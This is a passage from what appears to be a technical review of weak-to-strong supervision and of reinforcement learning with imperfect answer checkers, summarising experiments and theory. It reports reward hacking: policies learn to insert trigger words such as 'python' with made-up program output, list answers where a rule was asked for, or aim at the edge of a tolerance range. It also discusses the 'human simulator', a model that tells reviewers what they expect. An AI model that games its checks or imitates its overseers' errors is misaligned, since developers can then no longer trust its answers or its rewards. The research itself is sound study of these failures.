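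The researchers could not explain why reward modelling went so badly, but they improved it by first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred, and then training it on the weak labels. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. On chess, using models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, improved results. That method brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

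### Signs of copying

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards that outcome, and Burns and colleagues expect a student with unlimited training data to reach it. They looked in several ways for signs that students were copying their supervisors.

In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose early in training, then fell well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the data). The student hadn't seen any example twice, so repeated exposure to the same wrong labels can't explain the fall. The student was apparently learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples.

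Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks, compared with training to the end. But finding that point requires correct labels. On language tasks, using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR 10 points lower than using the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues had the same difficulty with validation labels generated by rules.

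The next measure was student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. Suppose that a supervisor gets 70 out of 100 yes/no questions right. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. Now take a student that gives the supervisor's answer on 66 of the 70 and also on 18 of the 30 that the supervisor gets wrong:

| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
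|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70) | 66 | 4 |
| Supervisor wrong (30) | 18 | 12 |

The student agrees with its supervisor on 84 questions and is right on 78. It corrected 12 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, copied the other 18, and got 4 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. An agreement rate above the supervisor's accuracy always means that the student copied some mistakes, because the supervisor gave only 70 right answers for it to agree with. Burns and colleagues found consistently high agreement on all three kinds of task, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

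Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The researchers suggest that a smaller pretrained model's errors may be hard for a larger one to reproduce, at least from limited data.

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still have learned something about the task. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the large model's activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a copy first fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the fine-tuned model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

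### The human simulator

Burns and colleagues doubt that copying will stay this limited when the supervisor is a person. They cite a 2022 report on eliciting what a model knows, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu warned of a "human simulator". This is a model that learns from human supervision to give the answer a person would give instead of its own best prediction.

Suppose a model is trained on human reviewers' labels to judge whether programs are safe. The reviewers are right about most programs, so an honest judge and a simulator of the reviewers give the same answers on those. They differ when a program has a flaw too subtle for the reviewers to notice. The reviewers label such a program "safe", so training penalises the honest judge and favours the simulator. Only programs like this can show which of the two the model has learned to be, but they are hard to collect as a test set because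 the people who would have to label them correctly miss the flaws.

A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, which should help it predict what people will say. The students in the experiment had no comparable preparation for predicting a small GPT model's answers, so the results may understate how much of a problem copying would be with human supervisors.

### Training the student to trust its own answers

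If a large student already knows more than its supervisor, it may help to let the student disagree. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. On a yes/no question, let f_w be the supervisor's probability of "yes". Let f̂ be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Training then moves the student towards a mixture of the two:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f$$

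Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, but the student gives it 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning has α = 0 and pulls the student up towards 70%. With α = 0.75, the student's 20% rounds to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%, so the student moves slightly further from the supervisor's answer.

The weight α rose from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for rounding also moved, so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes". That proportion matched the balanced datasets, but setting the cut-off this way requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be. The researchers consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

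The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest student. Students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels they had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students.

The loss makes the student more confident in its existing answers, right or wrong. This can help when those answers are better than the supervisor's, but the formula includes no test of whether they are.

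The more conventional remedies of stronger weight decay, dropout and adding random noise to the labels brought no significant improvement. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Mistakes that are easy or impossible to copy

In the main experiments, the supervisor's mistakes were whatever a small model happened to get wrong. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easy the mistakes were to copy. That appendix is the part of their work closest to the case where the labels come from a rule.

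The researchers ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized GPT model, which turned each question into a long list of numbers. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list. Each student was a linear classifier that used more of the list, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 13,000 more for the students. For comparison, the researchers also made a set of equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, and a third set that combined the two kinds of error.

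| Source of the mistakes | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| A classifier the student can reproduce exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor, with agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips of correct labels | Much higher accuracy than the labels |
| A classifier using 300 numbers, plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the 300-number classifier before the flips |

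In the combined case, the student filtered out the random flips and ended up close to the underlying classifier. It was more accurate than its labels, but apparently still made most of the classifier's systematic mistakes. Being more accurate than the labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the task. If an answer key contains both typing slips and errors from a rule, a model can become more accurate than the key by correcting the slips while still following the rule.

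For another experiment, the researchers returned to the language tasks and the full models, and made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak supervisor's but with different questions mislabeled. One set had wrong labels on the longest questions, another on the shortest, and others on random questions or on those where the large model was least confident. The results varied widely. Students began to fit the errors much sooner when the longest questions were mislabeled than when the labels came from a real weak supervisor. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

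Length is a simple surface feature, so errors that depend on it come close to a labelling rule. But the student still has to do the task to match these labels, because it must know the right answer to reverse it on a long question. By contrast, a student can follow the largest-number rule for invoices without doing the task. The experiment shows that students quickly learn a simple pattern of errors, but it doesn't test whether they would abandon the task for an easier rule.

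In the last experiment, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's opinion, for example that the answer was correct, and then asking the student what it thought. PGR was 0.002 on average with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. Results with the confidence loss varied greatly between tasks, and it still helped on several of them. Apart from those cases, students lost nearly all their advantage once the supervisor's answer was in the question, even though their pretraining was unchanged.

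### When disagreement is an improvement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a result that helps explain these experiments. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They call the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels the misfit. Under certain conditions,

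$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. If the student fits the labels exactly, the misfit is 0 and the student does no better than the supervisor.

The geometric proof treats each possible set of answers as a point, with squared distance measuring the difference between two sets. The student can reach some region of points, and training takes it to the one closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that this region contains the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth must meet at a right angle or wider. If the angle were narrower, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth, so it wouldn't yet be at the closest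 point. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

Charikar and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, and the gain was close to the misfit. When they had the model with the better representation supervise the worse one, the misfit on the synthetic data matched the accuracy the student lost. A student's disagreement with its labels is therefore a good sign only if the student can represent the truth.

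The theorem doesn't cover classification. In the example with 100 yes/no questions, the student disagreed with its supervisor on 16. It was right on 12 of those and wrong on 4, for a net gain of 8 right answers. In the theorem, the gain is at least as large as the misfit, but on yes/no questions it can never exceed the number of disagreements.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends the analysis to several supervisors and to students that can't represent the truth exactly. In the simplest version, the student's error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The student filters out the rest. The paper describes two cases in which the supervisors' average error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because only in the second can the student represent the larger component of the supervisors'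 error. Choosing the most accurate labeller can therefore be a mistake if a less accurate one makes errors that the student can't learn.

Without correct labels, a developer may be unable to find out which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students that differ only in the hidden truth. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. A developer can't tell the two apart with any amount of unlabelled data, just as more votes couldn't correct the errors of the three labellers with a shared shortcut. These results hold for linear students and squared error, a very different setting from fine-tuning a whole language model.

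### A keyword rule that one student can copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) used a real labelling rule to study the classification of film reviews as positive or negative. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label.

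A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word zero. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into numbers reflecting its meaning. Reviews with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the classifier has trouble isolating the two words.

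Suppose a reviewer loved a film about a horrible crime. The rule may label this review negative, but it labels many reviews with a similar meaning positive. If the student treats similar reviews alike, copying the mistake would also make it get some of the correctly labelled reviews wrong, which discourages it from learning the mistake.

Lang and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let α be the rule's error rate on one class of reviews. The number c measures how closely the correctly labelled reviews are connected to the wrongly labelled ones through paraphrases. Any large enough group of the former must have paraphrases among the latter, making up more than c times the group's own share. For a student that always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, the bound is:

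$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the rule} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

A larger c makes the bound tighter, because each correct label then constrains the student's answers on more of the wrongly labelled reviews. The measured values were:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Connection through paraphrases (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Rule's error rate (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
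| Student's disagreement with the rule | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Student's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the formula gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272), or about 0.09, which is already below the rule's own error rate. The student did better still. For positive reviews the formula gives 0.37, so it promises no improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. (The student figures are the worst of five training runs.)

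The student trained on the two-word rule thus corrected the rule's mistakes on one class but not the other, a difference that overall accuracy would not show. The measurement of c is also approximate, because the researchers could not practically search every relevant group of reviews.

### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

A supervisor can also make mistakes that the student already tended to make. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. If two other models with the same accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity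 is 0.5.

That calculation comes from an older measure. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also uses the probabilities each model assigns and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This is a correlation, so other differences between the tasks may contribute, but it makes sense that a student learns more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own.

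They also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A developer who replaces an old labeller with a better one may get fewer errors, but more of those errors may match the student's own. In RLVR, those are the errors a policy is most likely to be rewarded for.

### Later tests

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original results, in which the confidence loss helped mostly when the gap between supervisor and student was much wider.

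EleutherAI also tried letting the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and removing labels that conflicted with a simple classifier on the student's activations. Neither consistently improved the results. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations which of its labels are correct, and then trains the student only on the labels that pass. The paper reports that the gains build up when each student becomes the supervisor of the next.

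Recent theory also suggests that more weak labels are not always better. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives an early improvement that depends on pretraining, then a plateau set by the supervisor's noise. In the model from *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the gain requires an intermediate number of weak labels. The paper cites large experiments on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

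Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, moved from short labels to full worked solutions. Their student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 60.2% on a mathematics test before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. They instead fine-tuned it on solutions by smaller models that had already been through reinforcement learning:

| Supervisor (own score) | Student trained on all solutions | Student trained only on solutions with correct answers |
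|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters (32.2%) | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters (59.0%) | 71.2% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that weak supervision recovers about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from the 79.0% in the table, which depends on using a correct answer key to filter the solutions. Without the filter, the same supervisor gives about 58%.

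The results for the smallest supervisor also show how the measure can mislead. Training on its unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The student still appears to have recovered 41% of the gap, because the calculation starts from the supervisor's score of 32.2%. By the same calculation, the student would have recovered 58% without this training.

Wrong solutions could be useful too. When Yuan and colleagues trained the student only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions that had wrong final answers, its average score on five tests rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. Using all the solutions gave 45.6%, and using only the correct ones gave 50.8%. The student must have learned something from the wrong solutions other than their final answers, perhaps to work step by step. So an improvement after training on a flawed key doesn't prove that the model learned anything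 from the key's answers.

### From imitation to reward

All these students learned by supervised fine-tuning, which, unlike RLVR, can teach a wrong label that the student would almost never have chosen. It pushes hardest on such labels. If the student assigns probability p to a label, the standard loss pushes up the label's logit with a strength of 1 − p, so a wrong label at 1% gets a push of 0.99, close to the maximum.

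An RLVR policy would rarely produce such an unlikely answer, so the key would rarely reward it. This protection is much weaker on yes/no questions, where an uncertain policy often gives different answers across samples.

The supervision also differs in form from an answer key. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the student on the supervisor's probabilities, so a 55% label had a different effect from a 99% one. An answer key usually stores a single answer with no record of how uncertain it was.

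In its reward-modelling experiments, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured only how accurately the student predicted people's preferences. It did not train a policy against the resulting reward model, and listed this as a question for future work. Later studies have trained policies on the verdicts of weaker models. In that setup, the policy can also search for responses that the weaker model wrongly accepts.

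## Errors planted in the checker of an arithmetic task

A policy can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. Random mistakes still weaken the reward, by an amount that is easy to calculate. The effect of systematic mistakes is harder to calculate, so Egashira and colleagues planted them in an otherwise perfect checker and recorded what the policy learned.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

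With random errors, right responses earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺, a difference of J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If a policy gets a question right with probability p, the average reward over all its responses is

$$\mu = p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jp$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward. In a large group, this leaves

$$\text{right: } (1-\rho^-) - \mu = J(1-p) \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+ - \mu = -Jp$$

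With a perfect checker, subtracting the average reward would leave 1 − p for right responses and −p for wrong ones, so random errors multiply both by J. At the earlier error rates of ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. If p is 0.25, the average reward is 0.275, which leaves +0.525 for right responses and −0.175 for wrong ones, or 70% of the +0.75 and −0.25 from a perfect checker.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full factor is J × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. In the example it is 0.68, close to J. But if the policy gets a question right only once in a hundred attempts, the same error rates give a factor of about 0.23. Over 90% of the accepted responses on that question are wrong, which obscures the signal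 from the few right ones.

### What the sign of J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this calculation into an equation for the policy's progress. Let b be the probability of a wrong response and η the learning rate. In the simplest version,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

The sign of J sets the direction of change, because everything it multiplies is positive. If J is above zero, wrong responses gradually disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is below zero, wrong responses take over. As long as J stays positive, more checker errors slow learning but don't change where the policy ends up. The equation also predicts no progress on a question the policy never gets right, because b is then 1 and the right side is zero.

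Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, the results were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
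| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive, stalled when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

More compute may not make up for errors in the reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Giving the noisy runs many more rollouts per question did not close the gap in accuracy. A KL penalty can also lower the accuracy that a noisy run finally reaches. The errors weaken the reward's pull on the policy, but the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point as strongly as before, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri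 and colleagues prove this for GRPO with random errors, and Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same result once they add the penalty.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.4, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% instead of 52.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6% instead of 52.8%. Part of the loss may come from their training set-up, since Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring GRPO's usual clipping raised scores with noisy rewards by about 6 points in a short test.

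The studies also differ on which errors do more harm. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues got worse results from false positives, but false negatives did more damage in the GSM8K experiments. The advantage gap between right and wrong responses, J/σ̃, may explain the difference. At a 13% success rate, a false-positive rate of 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.68, while a false-negative rate of 0.7 leaves 1.55. At an 80% success rate, the gaps are 1.26 and 0.70, respectively. By this measure, false positives do more harm when most responses are wrong, as in the Python experiment, and false negatives when most are right, which is more likely on grade-school problems.

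### Flipping the reward for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. They flipped rewards by question instead of by response, so every right rollout on a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1.

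On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the model started at about 5%. Its score peaked at 75.85% with no flips and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, training failed. J is −1 on a flipped question and +1 on the others, so its average is 0.2 with 40% flipped and 0 with 50%. These results match Rad and colleagues' prediction if what the policy learns on one question carries over to the rest.

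But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, even though the average J was 0.4. They also cite programming experiments in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points. Lv and colleagues had expected flips of individual verdicts to have little effect.

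In their second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and gave the policy a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that", with a penalty for repetition. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer. They conclude that training mostly brought out reasoning the model had learned in pretraining.

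### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can remove the bias from random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. A right response then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong one earns an average of 0, the same as with a perfect checker.

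Standard GRPO would undo this correction, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

One study estimated the error rates of reward models on 20% of the training questions by altering half of the correct answers and counting how often each model accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The estimates may not hold during training, because a reward model could accept a policy's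 real mistakes more or less often than it accepts deliberately altered answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "backward" correction and a "forward" one that needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. A simple weighting shows why one rate can be enough. Each accepted response gets a weight of ρ⁻, and each rejected one gets −(1 − ρ⁻). With ρ⁻ = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages −J. The unknown false-positive rate changes how hard training pushes against wrong responses, but training still pushes against them as long as J is positive.

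Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the share at about 10%. They report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

These formulas still assign a higher value to an accepted response than to a rejected one. With Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. That strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it can't help where the checker consistently accepts a wrong response and rejects the right one. The forward correction also failed on answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

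### Long sums with a faulty checker

Egashira and colleagues chose a task in which they could control every error. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited questions like this, so the policy never saw one twice and could not memorise answers. Each run had up to 500 updates, with 64 questions per update and four rollouts per question.

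They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a perfect checker, then repeated the training with one type of error planted in it. These are the shares of correct responses on 500 new questions:

| What the checker did wrong | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
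| Rejected right answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%. A delay means the policy learns more slowly but eventually does about as well as with a perfect checker. A plateau means it stops improving too early, and a collapse means it gets worse. These labels are approximate. With half of its right answers rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points short when training ended.

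The plateaus also look better than they are. Sampling less randomly, without any training, raised Qwen's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training with the "Certainly" checker brought it to 64.3%, only 11 points higher.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every response written in English, so at first almost no response earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

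### Near misses and one-sided tolerance

With a 10% tolerance, a checker accepts anything from 72 to 88 when the right answer is 80. Within about 50 updates, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers fell inside the accepted range. All four rollouts on a question then usually received a reward of 1, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The policy did not collapse, because getting close to the right answer still requires most of the arithmetic.

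Egashira and colleagues then cut the range in half, accepting near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This checker makes fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, yet it produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo. They suggest that one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. If the right answer is 80 and the checker accepts 80 to 88, about half the answers from a policy that scatters around 80 will fail. Aiming for 84 earns more reward but makes an exact answer less likely.

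The starting model also matters. With an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, two-sided tolerance led to collapse at every setting except the tightest, 0.01%. This model could probably already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses provided little signal for improvement.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" led to different results

The two keyword rules differ only in the word, but each word tended to appear with a different kind of answer. Responses that began with "Certainly!" usually then worked through the sum correctly. Responses containing "python" tended to present a short program followed by output the model had made up, since it had no way to run the program. In one example the right answer was 79.637 and the invented one was about −33.05.

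The checker gave a reward of 1 to every response containing the trigger word, "python", but rewarded other responses only when they were correct, which was about one time in five at first. Training therefore made the trigger more common, along with whatever usually accompanied it. Once nearly every response contained the trigger and earned 1, there was no difference in reward left to teach the policy to do the arithmetic correctly again.

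This is hard to predict from the error rate at the start. At first, few responses contain the trigger, so the false-positive rate is low and J is close to 1. By the end, the checker accepts everything, so the false-positive rate is 1 and J is 0. Rad and colleagues' equation allows J to change, but measuring J before training doesn't show how the policy will change it.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

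To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured whether the starting model's responses with a given trigger were better or worse than its other responses. For a trigger t, let Sₜ be the sampled responses that contain it, and let A\*(y) be the advantage that response y would have with a perfect checker. The conditional advantage is the average over those responses:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y)$$

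In a group of four rollouts with one right answer, the right rollout has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in the right rollout and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones.

The researchers then tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run of OLMo for each. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Four of them show the pattern:

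| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were rare or common. These phrases tend to accompany correct work, so they spread as the policy improves, until every response earns the reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common and did almost no harm if they were rare.

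"Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was about twice as common. If each rollout contains a phrase independently, "reason step by" appears in about 42% of groups of four rollouts and "let me verify" in about 22%. The rarer phrase has fewer chances to spread while ordinary correct answers, which also earn the full reward, become more common. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt's instructions instead of answering.

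A trigger has no effect if the starting model never produces it. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python", and it trained as if the checker were perfect. Unreliable triggers were also less harmful. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the word.

These two measurements explain the results well, but they come from one model on one task, with one run per phrase. To measure conditional advantage, a developer also needs correct verdicts on a sample of responses and must already suspect a trigger.

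### Occasional access to a perfect checker

A developer may be able to use a better checker for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating the faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one update in ten turned most of a plateau into a delay. In a 500-update run, the perfect checker would then grade 3,200 questions instead of 32,000. With the "python" trigger, using it on one update in ten only slowed the collapse, but using it on one in two prevented it.

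In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so every advantage was zero in the updates that used it. The policy learned only from the updates that used the perfect checker, but the other updates no longer undid what it had learned.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the basic checker had a similar error that nobody planted. It accepted a list of the eastbound trains in place of a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that a gap between the training reward and the stricter checker's score appeared at about update 250 and reached 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by update 500.

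Helff and colleagues also gave the puzzles to released models. They found such lists in answers from models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, but never in answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison of two training runs is better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour.

Together, the models gave 40 lists on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Some answers looked like general rules but named individual trains or cars, so a person skimming them could mistake them for real solutions.

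### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the effect of checker errors depends on the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final accuracy. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

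The arithmetic experiments strongly suggest that the type of checker error matters more than the error rate. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while accepting answers for containing a single keyword lowered it by 85. Halving the range of accepted near misses reduced the number of checker errors but made the result worse. The rate still matters within each type, as the results for random flips and the unreliable "python" trigger show.

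The conclusion's scope is less certain. Egashira and colleagues found the same outcomes with three training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but always on the same sums. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### From a faulty checker to a key written by a rule

A rule that writes the answer key can also reward a recognisable behaviour, such as reporting the largest number on an invoice, so we can calculate the conditional advantage of that behaviour. In the earlier example, the policy gave three right answers in eight on every invoice. On an ordinary invoice, those three answers reported the largest number, and each had a true advantage of +1.29. On a discriminating invoice, four answers reported the largest number, and each had a true advantage of −0.77. With four ordinary invoices for every discriminating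 one, the average true advantage of reporting the largest number is (12 × 1.29 − 4 × 0.77) / 16, or about +0.77.

This behaviour is common and usually correct, like the phrase "to the result". By analogy, the policy should plateau near the rule's accuracy of 80% instead of collapsing.

However, the checkers with planted false positives gave full reward to every right answer, so a policy that had mastered the arithmetic could not have gained anything by using a trigger. The invoice key gives no reward for the right answer on a discriminating item, so even a policy that does the task perfectly can raise its reward from 0.8 to 1.0 by switching to the rule. It also cannot avoid these false negatives by changing its format or language.

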